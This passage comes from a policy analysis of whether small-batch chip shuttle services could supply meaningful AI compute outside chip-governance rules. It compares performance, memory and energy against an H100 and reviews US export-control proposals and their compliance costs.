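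Tiny Tapeout fits about 1,000 gates in a tile. At half that density, to allow for a 180 nm process, the 12.92 mm² core of a full slot has room for about 400,000 gates. If each 8-bit multiplier needs 800 gates, including its adder and registers, 500 would fit. At 100 MHz, they would perform 100 billion multiplications and additions per second, so it would take 20,000 chips to match one H100's 8-bit throughput.

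Essenceia's second design supports this estimate. *Systolic Array with DFT v2* gives an area of 0.127 mm² at 130 nm for a 2 × 2 grid of floating-point multipliers, with a maximum speed of 100 MHz. Allowing twice that area for each grid, about 200 such multipliers would fit in a full slot. These are more complicated than 8-bit multipliers, and the area includes test circuits, so 500 simpler multipliers seems plausible.

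A 28 nm die of the same size could ideally hold about 41 times as many multipliers, or roughly 20,000, since (180/28)² ≈ 41. At 500 MHz, they would perform 20 trillion operations per second, a hundredth of what an H100 can do. Real chips achieve far less because they also need memory and control circuits. Siracusa, made on a finer process, performs 65.2 billion operations per second per mm², which would come to only 1.3 trillion on a 20 mm² die. Its designers wanted low power, so a team that cared only about speed could probably do better.

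| Chip | Operations per second | Chips to equal one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| SlugTPU at an assumed 50 MHz | 6.4 billion | about 310,000 |
| Full 180 nm slot of multipliers, 100 MHz | 100 billion | 20,000 |
| 20 mm² at 16 nm with Siracusa's density | 1.3 trillion | about 1,500 |
| 20 mm² at 28 nm, packed with multipliers, 500 MHz | 20 trillion | 100 |

### Why more chips don't close the gap

At wafer.space's price of $8,000 per thousand, 20,000 chips would cost $160,000 before packaging and circuit boards, so the price of the silicon would not rule them out. But a chip packed with multipliers has almost no memory, and its pins can't deliver data fast enough to keep the multipliers busy.

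If the 500 multipliers form a grid of about 22 × 22, each input byte passes through 22 multipliers and takes part in 44 operations. The grid then needs 2.3 gigabytes of input per second to run at full speed. A full wafer.space slot has 56 signal pins, which can carry 0.35 gigabytes per second at 50 million bits per second each, even if all of them carry input. The chip would perform about 15 billion operations per second, and matching an H100 would take 130,000 chips instead of 20,000.

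More on-chip memory would let the chip reuse its data, but would leave less space for multipliers. A full 180 nm slot could hold roughly 125 KiB, based on scaling from Xavier and assuming the same use of space. A language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights needs 8 gigabytes, so storing it would take more than 60,000 such chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory in its package.

External memory can provide enough capacity, but reading from it is slow. About 240 chips, each with 32 MiB of external memory as on KianV's board, could hold the 8-billion-weight model. KianV has 16 data pins for its memory, which at 50 MHz can carry 100 megabytes per second, so 240 chips together would read 24 gigabytes per second. The chips must read every weight once to produce each token (a word or part of a word), which limits them to at most three tokens per second. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second,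 enough for about 400 tokens per second.

Tests of the fabricated NeCTAr chip show this limit. The students ran a tiny language model whose 1.7 million weights didn't fit in the chip's cache, so they had to come from external memory over a single-wire link. The special circuits multiplied a large matrix about 100 times as fast as the processor cores did, but they sped up the language model only from 1.19 to 1.28 inferences per second. If each inference uses every weight once, that is about 4.4 million operations per second, less than 0.1% of the chip's peak.

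Chips that share a model also have to send each other their intermediate results. A matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights would spread across about 130 of the 125 KiB chips, and each result would combine contributions from about a dozen of them. This traffic uses the same pins as the external memory. An H100 has separate links to other accelerators that carry about 900 gigabytes per second, over 2,500 times the capacity of all 56 pins on a wafer.space chip. Placing the model carefully across the chips can reduce the traffic, but thousands of chips still need boards, wiring and a way to handle failed chips.

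Adding chips does not reduce the energy each operation takes. Fieldhouse and Tang cite simulations in which a basic gate uses 29 times as much energy at 130 nm as at 16 nm. If Siracusa's circuits followed the same rule, they would perform about 300 billion operations per joule at 130 nm. Essenceia's design for the 180 nm process runs at 3.3 V, compared with 1.8 V for Wildcat on SkyWater's 130 nm process. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the higher voltage would reduce the figure to about 90 billion. This estimate is generous because Siracusa's peak relies on low-precision weights.

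Even if its efficiency is rounded up to 100 billion operations per joule, a 180 nm chip would use almost 30 times as much energy per operation as an H100, which performs about 2.9 trillion operations per joule at its rated power of 700 W. The 20,000 chips would draw 20 kW to do the same arithmetic as one H100.

For a small job, that hardly matters. For a large one, it does. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, by the common rule of six operations per weight per token. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity compares as follows:

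| | 180 nm chips | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule | 100 billion | 2.9 trillion |
| Electricity | 2 million kWh | 70,000 kWh |
| Cost | $200,000 | $7,000 |

The figures in both columns are for chips running at full speed with 8-bit arithmetic, and they exclude external memory and cooling. Real training usually needs higher precision, so it would cost more on either kind of chip. The 20,000 chips would also take more than 11 years to finish, or about 74 years at the speed their pins allow. A developer with 1,000 H100s could do the same arithmetic in just over four days at full speed.

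At finer nodes, energy matters much less. Siracusa performs more operations per joule than an H100, although on less precise numbers. At 28 nm, the difficulty is getting data in and out of the chip. The packed 28 nm die would need about 70 gigabytes of input per second, nearly three times what a standard 64-bit DDR4 memory channel delivers. A small team would probably have to license an expensive memory interface and then find a way to connect many chips.

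### What these chips are good for

Many useful tasks need only a few million operations per second. The most obvious is controlling devices such as motors and thermostats, which change slowly compared with even a 30 MHz clock. wafer.space's first run included a replacement for the Z80, a classic 8-bit processor, and a chip with 23 tiny processor cores that have their own memory and can pass messages to one another. An earlier version of the Z80 replacement works on a Tiny Tapeout chip.

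Cryptography also suits old processes, because protecting a key or encrypting a short message takes little arithmetic. Cloneless1, from the same wafer.space run, derives a secret from random differences between chips, so an attacker can't reproduce the secret just by copying the layout. Its designer has received and packaged a die.

In sensing and radio, the digital part often matters less than the analog circuits around it. µTheia, on wafer.space's second run, recognises patterns of motion in the output of a special camera. Tiny Tapeout's November 2025 chip includes a transmitter for long-distance amateur radio, and Tiny Tapeout lists a Bluetooth receiver on its 180 nm test chip. These examples are designs sent for manufacture, not test results, but old processes can easily handle the signals involved.

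Small neural networks can run on very little power. *TsetlinKWS* (2025) describes a 65 nm design that recognizes a few spoken words. It covers 0.63 mm² and uses 16.58 microwatts, so a coin cell that powered nothing else could run it for more than four years. Tunheim and colleagues cite a 28 nm chip that sorts 237 small colour photographs a second into ten categories, using 0.9 mW. Siracusa can run larger networks, such as those for hand or eye tracking, and stores up to 4 MiB of weights on the chip to avoid fetching them from external memory.

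## What is within reach of someone who wants chips without governance features

The United States does not yet require governance features in chips, and the bill closest to requiring them covers only data-centre accelerators. Someone who wants a chip without these features can still buy almost any processor on the market. Shuttles would become a serious alternative only if governments extended such rules to ordinary computing devices.

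### What the American proposals require

As of early December 2026, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

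The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a June version of the Chip Security Act. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, a way to verify that nobody has diverted them to China or another embargoed country. The chip could report its location by answering a trusted server, but on-site audits and signed statements from a reliable owner also count, so an exporter might comply without any governance feature.

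The bill doesn't direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to the hardware. It exempts central processors, chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and all chips inside the United States. It places no security requirements on companies that only manufacture other people's designs.

Stricter requirements could follow, but the department would have two years to assess better mechanisms and up to two more to require them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises these deadlines, which were already in a March version of the bill. She also objects that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which could give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but both points follow from the bill's wording.

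The industry's position has shifted. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). That technology is software, so it doesn't need new circuits.

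### How far shuttle chips fall below the export limit

US export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). For a chip that multiplies matrices, TPP is the trillions of operations it performs per second times the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main limit is a TPP of 4,800.

SlugTPU, the small accelerator on wafer.space's second run, would perform 6.4 billion 8-bit operations per second at its assumed speed of 50 MHz. Its TPP is therefore 0.0064 × 8, or about 0.05, and the limit is some 94,000 times higher. The same calculation for other chips gives:

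| Chip | TPP | Share of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|
| SlugTPU, 180 nm, at an assumed 50 MHz | 0.05 | 0.001% |
| Full 180 nm slot packed with multipliers | 0.8 | 0.02% |
| Siracusa, 16 nm, with 8-bit weights | 7 | 0.2% |
| 20 mm² at 28 nm, packed with multipliers | 160 | 3% |
| Nvidia H100 | 16,000 | 330% |

The limit appears unchanged. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, uses 4,800, with lower limits of 2,400 and 1,600 for chips that pack more performance into each square millimetre. The Commerce Department amended its control list again in November, but neither Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) nor Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions a new limit in its overview of the changes. Even if the limit were 1,600 for every chip, SlugTPU would be about 31,000 times too slow to reach it.

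The lower limits depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) counts only the area of dies with non-planar transistors, such as the fin-shaped ones used at 16 nm. Transistors at 28 nm and older nodes are generally flat, so there is no area to divide by and in practice only the 4,800 limit matters.

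A chip made on an old process could still reach that limit. At the density assumed in the table, a 28 nm die of 600 mm², which fits in a standard reticle field, would reach 4,800. But it would consist almost entirely of multipliers and have no room to store data. A practical chip would need to be larger or run faster to reach 4,800.

### The checks that foundries already make

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that a logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI accelerator until someone shows otherwise. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes two ways to show this. A designer whom the US government has approved or authorised can attest to the chip's performance, or the manufacturer can package the chip outside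 China and other embargoed countries and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A 4 mm² shuttle chip has a few hundred million transistors at most.

Foundries must also check some of these customers and report on them to the government, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, left designers in certain countries with fewer ways to rebut the presumption. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers of advanced chips in countries such as Israel, unless they already have approval. Israeli universities, which qualify for Europractice's discounted prices, may therefore find a place at 16 nm or 7 nm harder to get. The presumption doesn't apply at 28 nm or on the open 130 nm and 180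 nm processes.

### What it would mean to cover every computing device

Manufacturers sell tens of billions of microcontrollers a year, many for less than a dollar. A chip can report its location only if it has a network connection, a secret key and a circuit that signs its replies, and the chip in a cheap thermostat may have none of these.

The smallest circuits for public-key signatures need on the order of 10,000 gates. That is 2–3% of what fits in a full wafer.space slot but ten times the capacity of a Tiny Tapeout tile. The designs on a Tiny Tapeout chip could probably share one such circuit, because only one design runs at a time.

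Legislators would also have to decide who is responsible. The Chip Security Act leaves out companies that only manufacture chips, so responsibility for a custom chip would fall on its designer, who on a shuttle may be a student or even a school pupil. Legislators could instead make the shuttle operator responsible. An operator can put a common block into every design, as Efabless did when it required every customer on Google's free runs to use its Caravel frame. Confirming that the block controls the rest of the chip would be much harder, because an engineer would have to understand each customer's circuit.

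FPGAs would be another difficulty because their owners can load new processor designs into them years after buying them. The law would have to cover either the blank chips or the design files. No rule for new chips would add governance features to the computers, phones and appliances people already own.

### What shuttle operators ask and see

An operator always receives the layout, so it knows how large the design is and how many dies the customer wants. The routine layout checks don't tell it what the chip is for. Conditions vary widely:

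| Service | Who can use it | Who can see the design |
|---|---|---|
| Europractice, TSMC runs | universities, research institutes and their spinouts, after signing a confidentiality agreement | the broker and the foundry |
| Cadence | anyone in the world who signs its legal agreement | Cadence and SkyWater |
| wafer.space | anyone who buys a slot | the operator and the foundry; on the second run, other customers could buy a wafer carrying everyone's chips |
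| IHP, low-price runs | designers who publish their work | everyone |
| Tiny Tapeout | anyone, except for designs that fall under US arms-export rules or most controls on goods with military uses | everyone |
| Google's free runs (ended) | anyone who published a design and completed an export-control agreement | everyone |

These conditions limit who can buy chips and which designs an operator accepts, but they don't require the chip to include any particular function. Academic eligibility is the strictest condition, but a company that doesn't qualify can go to another broker or directly to the foundry.

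Publishing a design lets outsiders examine it for anything worrying, but also lets anyone copy it. If a rule ever required a licence lock in every processor, people could still download the older designs that Tiny Tapeout and Google's programme published, many of them under an open licence.

### What each budget buys

The prices below come from the earlier calculations for each route and treat a euro as a dollar. They assume 20 mm² chips unless the table gives another size, and include dies that don't work. Prices for private runs at 180 nm include an allowance of $5 per chip for packaging and testing. Times run from a finished layout to the first chips.

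| Budget | What it buys | Node | Chips | Time | Attainable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of dollars | one to four Tiny Tapeout tiles, with boards | 130 or 180 nm | 1–5 | 6–12 months | a simple game, a motor controller, a very small processor |
| Under $15,000 | a full wafer.space slot ($8,000) | 180 nm | 1,000 bare dies | about 5 months | a small computer, encryption, recognising a few spoken words |
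| Under $15,000, research customers only | 1 mm² on a TSMC mini@sic run | 28 nm | about 100 | about 3 months | research circuits, a very small neural network |
| About $100,000 | multi-layer masks, six wafers and packaging | 180 nm | 8,800 | 3–6 months | the same as a wafer.space slot, in a small product |
| About $1 million | private masks, 75 wafers, packaging and nearly two years of one engineer's time | 180 nm | about 100,000 | 3–6 months | the same, in a mass-market product |
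| About $1 million, with unpaid engineers | a shuttle place, 11 extra wafers and a licensed memory interface | 28 nm | 1,000 | 3–6 months | running a small language model |
| $10 million or more | a purpose-built accelerator, private masks, 25 wafers, memory, boards and one replacement mask set | 28 nm | 84,000 | 3–6 months per attempt | running language models, some training |

The times do not include design work. A customer in the bottom row should expect the whole project to take at least two years if the first version fails.

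A customer who stays at 180 nm and spends $1 million instead of $8,000 gets a hundred times as many chips, but they are no more capable. A big improvement in performance requires experienced engineers and a move to 28 nm, where fast memory interfaces are available.

### Could these chips train a large AI model?

The November export rule gives a rough idea of how much computing the US government considers significant. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s.

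Reaching the same figure would take 15 million 180 nm chips packed with multipliers. At wafer.space's price, they would cost $120 million and fill 375 runs of 40 slots each. Since October 2025 wafer.space has offered only three runs, so nobody could order that many slots unnoticed.

A private run would be far cheaper. The 15 million chips would need about 10,300 wafers, which would cost $8 million at 2016 prices, and packaging at $1 per chip would add $15 million. But the chips would draw 15 MW and use about $13 million of electricity a year. By comparison, 750 H100s would cost about $22 million at $30,000 each and use less than $500,000 of electricity a year. These figures assume that the 180 nm chips run at full speed, but their pins could supply data fast enough for only about 15% of that speed.

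The claim that shuttles matter little for large-scale training is therefore well supported at 180 nm. At 28 nm, a shuttle can't supply enough chips, and anyone who needed tens of thousands would move to a private run.

### Ordinary chips are cheaper

Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card, in 2021 at $329. It performs about 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 12 GB of memory. To match that speed, a customer would need all 1,000 dies from an $8,000 wafer.space slot, even if every die were packed with multipliers. The customer would still have to buy the memory.

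The same is true of the simplest devices. The Raspberry Pi Pico, a small controller board from the same year, cost $4 at launch and has two 133 MHz processor cores. A bare wafer.space die costs $8, and the fastest anyone has run the simpler version of KianV is 34.5 MHz.

The Chip Security Act would not cover either product, because neither is a data-centre chip. If a later law did, people could still use the ones already in circulation. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, so this stock would last a long time, although second-hand prices would presumably rise.

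A custom chip makes sense for someone who needs a circuit that nobody sells, doesn't trust the chips on sale, or is planning for when existing chips without governance features wear out. The first two groups already use shuttles. The third would have little reason to start until years after a law requiring those features took effect.

### Low-power devices and small models

Shuttle chips are fast enough for many low-power devices. The *TsetlinKWS* design, which recognises a few spoken words, covers 0.63 mm² at 65 nm. If it scaled perfectly, it would cover about 5 mm² at 180 nm, and the core of a full wafer.space slot could hold two copies. For $8,000 plus the cost of packaging, a group could put such a circuit in 1,000 devices.

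How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. If a government wants to know where large amounts of AI computing are, a thousand speech-recognition chips make no difference. If it wants to control what individual devices can do, such as encrypting messages or steering a vehicle, even one unrestricted chip could defeat the rule. But ordinary microcontrollers can already do those things, so shuttles would add little until microcontrollers became scarce.

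Better small AI models could change this. KianV's board has enough memory for a language model with about 32 million 8-bit weights, which the chip could run at most at three tokens per second. A model with 8 billion weights is 250 times as large. If researchers halved the model size needed for a given task every year, in about eight years a 32-million-weight model would do what an 8-billion-weight model does now. They may not be able to keep that up, since a model that small has little room to store facts.

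At 28 nm the models don't have to improve. A chip with an ordinary DDR4 memory channel could read a model with a billion 8-bit weights about 25 times a second, which is enough to generate text faster than most people read. That takes about 50 billion operations per second, 1/400 of what a packed 20 mm² die could perform. The 28 nm row at $1 million describes such a chip. The shuttle place and extra wafers cost $334,000, and the memory interface, clock generator and standard cells bring the total to $984,000, which leaves $16,000 for engineers.

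Chips that each run a useful language model look like the strongest case for worrying about small custom runs, because a thousand of them would be a real capability, although for now a second-hand phone can run a model of the same size.

### Private runs at 28 nm

A well-funded organisation could order its own 28 nm masks. The 25 wafers in one lot would cost $190,000 and hold about 84,000 dies of 20 mm² each. If each die performed 20 trillion operations per second, the lot would total 13.4 million TPP, which is equal to about 840 H100s and exceeds the government's 12 million threshold for data centres.

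The full cost is much larger. Khazraee and colleagues estimated $4.3 million for an accelerator at this node, including masks and licences. Packaging and testing at $12 per chip would add $1 million, and even $20 per chip for memory and circuit boards would add $1.7 million. The total is about $7.2 million if the first version works.

Gaming cards would still be cheaper. About 16,800 RTX 3060s would perform as many operations per second and cost $5.5 million at their launch price. They also come with memory and working software.

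The chips would also fall well short of 20 trillion operations per second, because one DDR4 channel can supply only about 37% of the data needed for that speed. At Siracusa's density, which its designers reached on a finer process, the whole batch would match about 55 H100s.

A second lot would need no new design or masks and would cost about $2.9 million. To beat gaming cards on price, its chips would have to reach a little over half of the ideal speed, which is still more than one memory channel allows. A team could license more channels or arrange the circuit to reuse data better. Private runs could therefore make sense for a government or large company that can no longer buy suitable chips and wants hundreds of thousands of its own.

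By then the customer would be placing a multimillion-dollar order with one of the few foundries that offer 28 nm, and would use a shuttle only to test a prototype, if at all. A government could ask those foundries to check large orders for AI accelerators at mature nodes, much as they already do at 16 nm and below. These checks would cover the customers who could accumulate significant computing power without affecting the student who orders ten processors.

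### The case for open access

Cheap shuttles have let thousands of people make their first chip. Students learn things from a manufactured chip that they may not learn from a simulation, as the faults in Caravel showed, and researchers can publish designs for others to reproduce. Any rule that shut down the open shuttles would affect all these users, but someone with $10 million would still have other options.

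Shuttles can also help researchers build hardware that people can verify, including the hardware behind governance features. Many proposals for such features rely on something like a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs code the processor's owner can't read or change and proves to others which code it is running. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) points out that the commercial versions used in blockchain applications don't protect against physical attacks, and that users must trust the manufacturer to have built the chip as described and kept no copy of its keys.

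Bellemare proposes open designs, and microscope images that show whether a finished chip matches its design. The chip would derive its secret key from random variations in its own circuits, as Cloneless1 does, so the manufacturer would never know the key. If two governments wanted to use location-reporting chips to monitor an agreement, each would need a method like this to make sure the other hadn't hidden anything in the chips.

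Bellemare describes an early research programme rather than a finished chip. Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Old processes are a sensible place to start checking because their larger features are easier to photograph, and an $8,000 slot provides enough dies to destroy a few while examining them under a microscope.

### What extra duties would cost

Even the 2025 foundry checks, which apply to large companies and advanced chips, raised enough questions for the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) to devote a whole part to them. A shuttle operator has far less money for compliance. At Khazraee and colleagues' rates, an engineer costs about $190,000 a year with benefits and supplies, or $95 an hour. A one-day review of each design would therefore cost $760:

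| Order | Designs to review | Cost of one-day reviews | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private 28 nm run | 1 | $760 | 0.03% of the $2.44 million for masks and wafers |
| Full wafer.space run | 40 | $30,400 | about 10% of slot sales at standard prices |
| Tiny Tapeout chip | 300 | $228,000 | 15 times the income from 300 tiles |

Tiny Tapeout couldn't survive that without a large subsidy. Even a 15-minute review would cost about $7,100 per chip, nearly half of what it earns from the tiles. An automated check would be much cheaper, and Tiny Tapeout already runs several on every design. But software that checks for a standard governance block can't easily verify that the rest of the circuit obeys it.

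Exempting every chip with a TPP below 1 would avoid most of this burden. Even a full 180 nm slot packed with multipliers would be exempt. A packed 28 nm die would have a TPP 160 times the limit, so the foundry would still have to review it.
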